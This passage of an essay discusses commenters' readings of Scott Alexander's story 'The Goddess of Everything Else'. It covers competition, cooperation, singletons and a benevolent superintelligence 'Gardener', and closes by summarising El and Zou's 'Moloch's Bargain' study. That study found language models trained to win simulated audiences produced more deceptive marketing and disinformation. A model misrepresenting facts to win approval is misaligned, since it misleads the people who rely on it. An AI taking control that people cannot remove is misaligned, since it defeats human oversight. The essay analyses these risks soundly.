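Several commenters objected that the story credits the Goddess of Everything Else with cooperation that her sister's competition produces. Devin Helton wrote that competition pushes groups to "cooperate, to bind together, to invent technology". Without that pressure, he thought, people squabble and parasitic factions form, until a more united group conquers them. Matthew O saw the whole story as an arms race in which individuals have to give up more and more to their group to survive against other groups. A body destroys cells that stop contributing, and he expected a tightly united humanity to treat its defectors no more gently.

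A commenter called TD described the story's method of producing cooperation as joining forces with those most like you to defeat those least like you. "World peace is world conquest", he wrote, adding that this is good only if you are not among the purged. The cells left behind in the swamp and the enslaved families of the losing tribes are some evidence for his reading.

Rosen rewrote the goddess's bargain to make the same point. In his version, the creatures ask the God of Cancer for permission to kill, consume, multiply and conquer "at a higher level", and he agrees without being tricked, because he does not care who benefits. According to another commenter, the philosopher Nick Land made a similar argument in his own response to the story. Land thinks that selection, however cruel, builds everything worth having, and in his essay *Hell-Baked* he wrote that "everything of value has been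 built in Hell". Alexander knew this line of thought well. He argues with Land at length in his Moloch essay, and one of the links above the story leads to Land's *War in Heaven*.

A reader called LCL gave the best reply to Helton, arguing that the story already agrees with him. The creatures keep saying that they belong to the Goddess of Cancer, and her sister, the Goddess of Everything Else, never asks them to disobey. LCL thought the sister was really a daughter, a name for the surprising things that competition produces when it works on larger and larger groups. The text supports this, since the Goddess of Everything Else tells the tribes that the more they follow the Goddess of Cancer, the more firmly they will be bound to her own service.

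LCL's reading answers the charge that Alexander got the mechanism wrong. It is a weaker answer to concerns about the losers, and it also leaves a question about the winners. A commenter called Mengsk compared the future of cooperation to the Borg, the *Star Trek* villains who share a single mind. He argued that the cells of a body cooperate so well because none has any purpose apart from the body. The Goddess of Everything Else promises art and variety, but competition between groups rewards those only when they help the group win.

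Yudkowsky's *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow* suggests how something more could have survived. Natural selection favoured parents who looked after their children, because those children lived to have children of their own. Competition thus produced parents who cared for their children out of love. A loving mother wants her child to be happy. She is not trying to spread her genes, and she may never have heard of them.

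If that is right, the cells and animals are mistaken when they say their only goals are to kill, consume, multiply and conquer. Evolution gave animals hunger, lust and affection, which led them to multiply often enough in the places where they evolved. Paul Torek made the point in the comments with a short sequel in which the humans answer "Badly" when Cancer says, "But I programmed you!"

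## Does the happy ending need a benevolent superintelligence?

On her last visit, the Goddess of Everything Else tells people that "nothing is left" of the nature her sister gave them. The biology doesn't support a claim this strong. In yeast and elephants, competition produces cooperation but also continues, while the last scene depends on competition ending.

Alexander does not explain how Darwinian competition stops. The goddess sings of rewritten genomes, and of brains and bodies "set loose from Darwinian bonds", so somebody must engineer these changes. She also sings of "omnibenevolent angels" who rule, but they appear only in her song. The line "As soon as she spoke it was so" follows her other three visions but not this one. People then leave for the stars, and Alexander never says whether any angels rule them there.

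Jeremy, a Slate Star Codex reader, asked whether the scene referred to superintelligence, because he expected competition to survive in a civilisation of any size without something like it. Another reader, Hackworth, was troubled by the idea of being "ruled over" and wondered whether the rulers were benevolent AI. Alexander did not answer either of them.

### If the trend simply continues

The goddess says her long work on people's nature was enough to bring about the happy ending, and she gives no credit to machines. On this reading, the angels just represent the next level of cooperation, whatever it looks like.

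A commenter called JenniferRM worked out what this would mean for the design of AI. As she tells it, the young Yudkowsky hoped to make an AI good by having it trace its goals back to the programmer who typed them in, and then to the wishes that led the programmer to type them. But it is hard to know where the AI should stop. The programmer's wishes came from evolution, which favours whatever copies itself. Yudkowsky nicknamed evolution Azathoth, after a mindless god in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. An AI that took evolution as its final authority might fill the universe with human DNA. Under his later proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, the AI would stop at people and do what they would want if they knew more and had thought about it for longer.

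JenniferRM saw Alexander's story as a challenge to that proposal. If the story describes evolution better than Azathoth does, evolution keeps building new layers of cooperation, almost by accident. An AI that traced its goals all the way back might find that pattern and continue it, which would weaken the case for fixing human values in the machine by design. She was not sure that either myth was true. She also recalled Yudkowsky's earlier answer to this kind of optimism, that people who expect the universe to be fair make terrible plans.

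Another reason for caution is that each new layer of cooperation in the story has left somebody out, starting with the cells that stayed in the swamp. If AIs form the next layer by cooperating with one another, the trend toward cooperation could continue without people.

In a more modest version of this reading, people still have some work to do. In the LessWrong posts that modelled the two goddesses as two different games, nothing short of a superintelligence will help if Moloch's game is the only one, because somebody would have to change the payoffs for the whole world at once. If both games exist side by side, people can extend the better one bit by bit, by favouring rules and customs that help cooperative organisations outgrow the others and that other organisations will want to copy. The Goddess of Everything Else works in roughly this way until the last scene.

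### Angels that somebody has to build

In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander had already argued for building something like the angels on purpose. He wrote that the only way to stop competition from eroding human values was to "install a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values". He took the method from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI that could improve its own design would become better at improving it, so the first such AI might get far enough ahead to suppress all its rivals permanently. "In the very near future, we are going to lift something to Heaven," Alexander wrote. He thought it might be Moloch or something on humanity's side.

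Bostrom calls a world with a single highest authority of this kind a singleton. The word came up on Slate Star Codex when James D. Miller asked whether the happy ending would have to break the second law of thermodynamics. Usable energy runs down, so he expected selection to favour those best at taking it from others. Another reader answered that the whole point of a singleton is to end selection. Miller replied that he had not read the goddess as a singleton.

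Sam Rosen did think the ending needed a designer. His God of Cancer lets creatures kill and conquer "at a higher level". He thought a deity designed to protect human values, which he called the God of Foresight, would strike a different bargain. The God of Foresight offers the God of Cancer a lot of multiplying in exchange for an end to killing, consuming and conquering. The God of Cancer accepts because multiplying is the only thing he wants for its own sake.

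Natural selection does not enforce Rosen's bargain. If some people agree to multiply peacefully and others do not, the others may take their resources. The God of Foresight therefore has to enforce the deal as well as propose it, which makes him a Gardener. Multiplying also requires consuming something. The goddess may be more careful than Rosen on this point, perhaps by accident, since she says people are no longer driven to multiply, conquer and kill, but does not mention consuming.

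The Moloch essay also contains a gentler figure who is more like the goddess: Elua, a god of love, art and human values whom Alexander borrowed from Jacqueline Carey's fantasy novel *Kushiel's Dart*. Elua seems far too soft to survive among gods like Moloch. "Somehow Elua is still here," Alexander writes, adding that Elua's enemies tend to meet with "unfortunate accidents". Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the risks of AI, noticed that this fits poorly with the rest of the essay. If goodness is only one possible goal among many, it is unclear why it would have an advantage over the goal of making paperclips. Carlsmith describes goodness in Alexander's essay as "devious and subtle", the goddess's phrase for her powers, though he does not mention the story.

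Alexander thus had both answers in 2014, since Elua survives without anyone knowing how and the Gardener wins because somebody builds him. The story is almost entirely about a goddess like Elua, but half a sentence later on puts angels in charge.

### The defector who makes copies

Nate Gabriel wrote a continuation in verse that gives the Goddess of Cancer one more turn. She steps out of a star, looks over her sister's "galaxy-spanning and perfect utopia" and gives her usual command. Most people ignore it, but "it only takes one to defect and to gain". The people are ems, human minds running as software. An em can copy itself at once and edit its copies to work without rest. The copies give up one human value after another for a slight advantage, until the galaxy is full of activity but nobody is left to enjoy it.

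In the prisoner's dilemma model, too, a single defector is enough to start the decline of a population of cooperators. Copying makes the problem worse because even a small difference in growth rate compounds. Suppose a trillion minds live in the goddess's galaxy, their numbers grow by 1% a year, and one of them starts a line of copies that grows by 2%. After about 2,800 years, that line makes up half the population. Light takes roughly 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so distant minds would not yet know the line existed.

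In Robert Liguori's short reply to Gabriel, a defector boasts of being better than anyone else. The others ask, "Are you better than all of us, all at once?" and the defector reconsiders. This is a good answer if the others notice in time and can agree on what they have seen. But defectors can also exploit this kind of policing. Another commenter continued the scene with people who falsely accuse their neighbours of defecting, so that honest cooperators join in destroying the innocent.

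A more ordinary version of Gabriel's worry concerns birth rates. A commenter called SUT observed that people in rich countries now have only about enough children to replace themselves, which looks like evidence that they no longer obey the Goddess of Cancer's command to multiply. Mary replied that the long-run outcome will depend on which countries' citizens have the most children. If a wish for large families passes from parents to children, through genes or upbringing, it will become more common unless something counteracts it, so selection may still be shaping future generations even if people today feel free of the Goddess.

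Rewriting genomes could in principle break that link, since people could decide what their children inherit. But The_Dancing_Judge asked in the comments who would do the rewriting. If parents choose freely, those who choose fertile and ambitious children will have more descendants. Having one authority choose for everybody would make the happy ending depend on a benevolent power again.

A commenter called "ad" added to the complaint that the journey to the stars is itself a conquest, saying that the travellers would go on consuming and multiplying, and would kill whenever they met another ecosystem or ran short in their own. Darcey loved the goddess until the end, when the goddess seemed to decide that spreading human life across the cosmos was the highest good. Darcey compared her to Weston, the villain of C. S. Lewis's novel *Perelandra*, who excuses anything that helps life spread.

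The best defence is that the goddess changes why people spread. She says they are no longer "driven" to multiply, which leaves them free to do it for other reasons, such as curiosity or a wish to share a good life with more people. If the stars they reach are empty, they conquer nobody. This answers Darcey better than it answers "ad", because Alexander never says what the travellers would do if somebody already lived there.

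### Everything else includes paperclips

Alphaceph, another commenter on Slate Star Codex, doubted that ending competition would be enough for a happy ending. He thought the Goddess of Everything Else was really a goddess of organisation, and that a paperclip maximiser would serve her as well as a humane ruler would. A paperclip maximiser is an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns everything, including people, into them. Its factories would never fight one another, so its galaxy would count as a success if cooperation were the only standard.

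Eli made a similar complaint about the goddess's name. He divided the world into the particular things people want and the vast number of alternatives that would horrify them, rather than into cancer and everything else. He therefore thought a random move away from evolution would probably lead to one of those alternatives.

In her defence, the goddess never praises order for its own sake. She shows her listeners tigers, friendship, music and pictures of flowers in the margins of books, and she promises billions of beings, "every one different", which no paperclip maximiser would offer. But her taste is so reliably human that Alphaceph's objection returns as a question about where she got it. Competition might lead creatures to cooperate, but it gives them no particular reason to love calligraphy. Anyone who wanted to build her angels would have to give the machines that taste deliberately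 or find a way for them to learn it from people.

A LessWrong viewer warned that the film's ending could mean the end of beauty. He compared the problem to designing a game. Players who have solved a game get bored, so the designer must either keep releasing new material or find a way for them to enjoy the same game forever. Contentment conflicts with the desire for something better. He suspected that the game people are playing now, with death and destruction in it, might already be the best one, and that winning would end it.

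The goddess seems to promise her people a life "in contentment" while she beckons them on to things "still more strange and enticing". That may be a contradiction, or it may describe a happy person with an interesting job. A chess player can want badly to win without wanting the loser to starve, so people could keep rivalry and difficulty while giving up most of the killing. The viewer has a stronger objection to her claim that nothing remains of people's old nature. Parental love is part of what evolution gave them, so removing all of that nature would remove the love too. A charitable viewer has to assume that she means only the drive to spread at any cost.

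### Stalin in the garden

Alexander knew that a Gardener could be a tyrant. In the Moloch essay he writes that if someone with a god's-eye view coordinates everything, "you risk Stalin", and that without any central authority people fall into every trap Moloch can devise. He calls this a hard problem. Carlsmith, in a section headed "Moloch and Stalin", points out that Alexander picks a side by the end of the essay when he says a Gardener is the only way.

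Carlsmith's deeper criticism is that the Gardener resembles the thing he is supposed to prevent. People fear an AI that wants to rule the universe and use everything in it for its own purposes. But Alexander says in the essay that he wants humans, or something that respects them, to rule the universe. Yudkowsky wants to "eat the galaxies" and turn them into living beings who look about with wonder, which is very close to the goddess's galaxy "lit up with consciousness". If both sides want the galaxy, the only complaint left against the AI is that it has the wrong values. Carlsmith thinks this leaves out much of what people learned from the twentieth century. Checks and balances, individual rights and tolerance of different ways of life all limit what the powerful can do, including those who are sure they mean well.

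He does not conclude that all central power is bad. He shares Yudkowsky's concern about AI and thinks the law should stop people from building bioweapons in their basements. If the same reasoning applies to AI, he would accept the consequences. He also distinguishes between people who would accept power if it came without ethical problems and people who are actively trying to become dictator.

Alexander could reply that his angels are "omnibenevolent", so by definition they are not tyrants. That settles the matter only within the story, because real people would have to judge a machine's goodness before handing it control. In the Moloch essay, Alexander also considers a human monarch, who has no rivals and so might escape the incentives that trap everyone else. A LessWrong reader objected that a monarch depends on generals and bureaucrats and must constantly compete to keep them loyal. An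 AI might not need their support, in which case it would be freer from competitive pressure than any king, but also much harder to remove if its values turned out to be slightly wrong.

When the commenter Bugmaster said that every attempt at utopia had ended in devastation, another reader answered with one of Alexander's examples. Vaccination worked, even though a government plan to inject every child with microorganisms to improve society sounds like the start of a dystopian novel. The example does show that grand plans can succeed. But doctors could test a vaccine on a few people first and stop if it harmed them, and no such trial is possible for a Gardener over the whole universe.

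Some people now look for a way to avoid both a Stalin-like ruler and the traps of competition. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in February 2026, the philosopher Will MacAskill argued against aiming superintelligence at any specific utopia, because permanently locking in today's best guess would also lock in its mistakes. He thought a coalition of democracies would be a safer builder than any single actor. A coalition would still concentrate a great deal of power, but its members could check one another. MacAskill's argument against a fixed utopia fits the goddess, who always beckons people onward, better than it fits a permanent Gardener.

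### Training AI to win an audience

If the happy ending does need a benevolent superintelligence, companies competing for customers may well be the ones to build it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how a small amount of such competition affects a language model. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. A model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or story. Another AI played twenty people with different personalities, who each said what they thought of the versions and chose the one they preferred.

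The researchers then trained the model on the version the majority chose. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Finally, a stronger AI compared new messages with the original facts and flagged the harmful ones. The figures below are for the second method.

| Share of messages flagged | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
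| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

The models got worse after training in nine of the ten comparisons, although the researchers had told them to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news article said at least 78.

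Most of the changes are small, and the paper's summary oversimplifies them. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% raised deception by only 5.7%. The 6.3% also reflects the preferences of simulated customers, not actual sales. They preferred the trained model's pitch about 56% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. El and Zou also tested one set of sales pitches with real people, who chose the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons.

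Success and dishonesty did not always increase together. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. With the simpler training method, Qwen's sales pitches won almost no extra customers, yet misrepresentation still rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. The Qwen result differs from the Moloch essay, where competitors give up a value because they gain by it.

The training resembles the Goddess of Cancer's "winnowing", since it makes variants and keeps the winner, and some honesty disappears without anyone asking for lies. But the experiment is a poor test of the Goddess of Everything Else, because the simulated customers saw only the messages. Honesty might have been an advantage if they could check a claim, return a bad product or remember who had misled them. The experiment is more relevant to the angels, because it suggests that an AI can pick up bad habits from the people it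 is learning to please.

El and Zou took their title from Alexander's Moloch essay, which they cite, and do not mention the goddess. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025), a post on a linguistics blog, puzzled over why they had chosen Moloch rather than Baal or Dagon until the paper's bibliography supplied the answer. (One reader there was more interested in the decimal places, and said that they made him 73.8% more likely to go and do some gardening.)

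The story and the film seem to have played very little part in the AI debate of 2025 and 2026, apart from the LessWrong posts about the two games. People who want a name for the race between AI companies call it Moloch, but they seldom mention the goddess who beats him.
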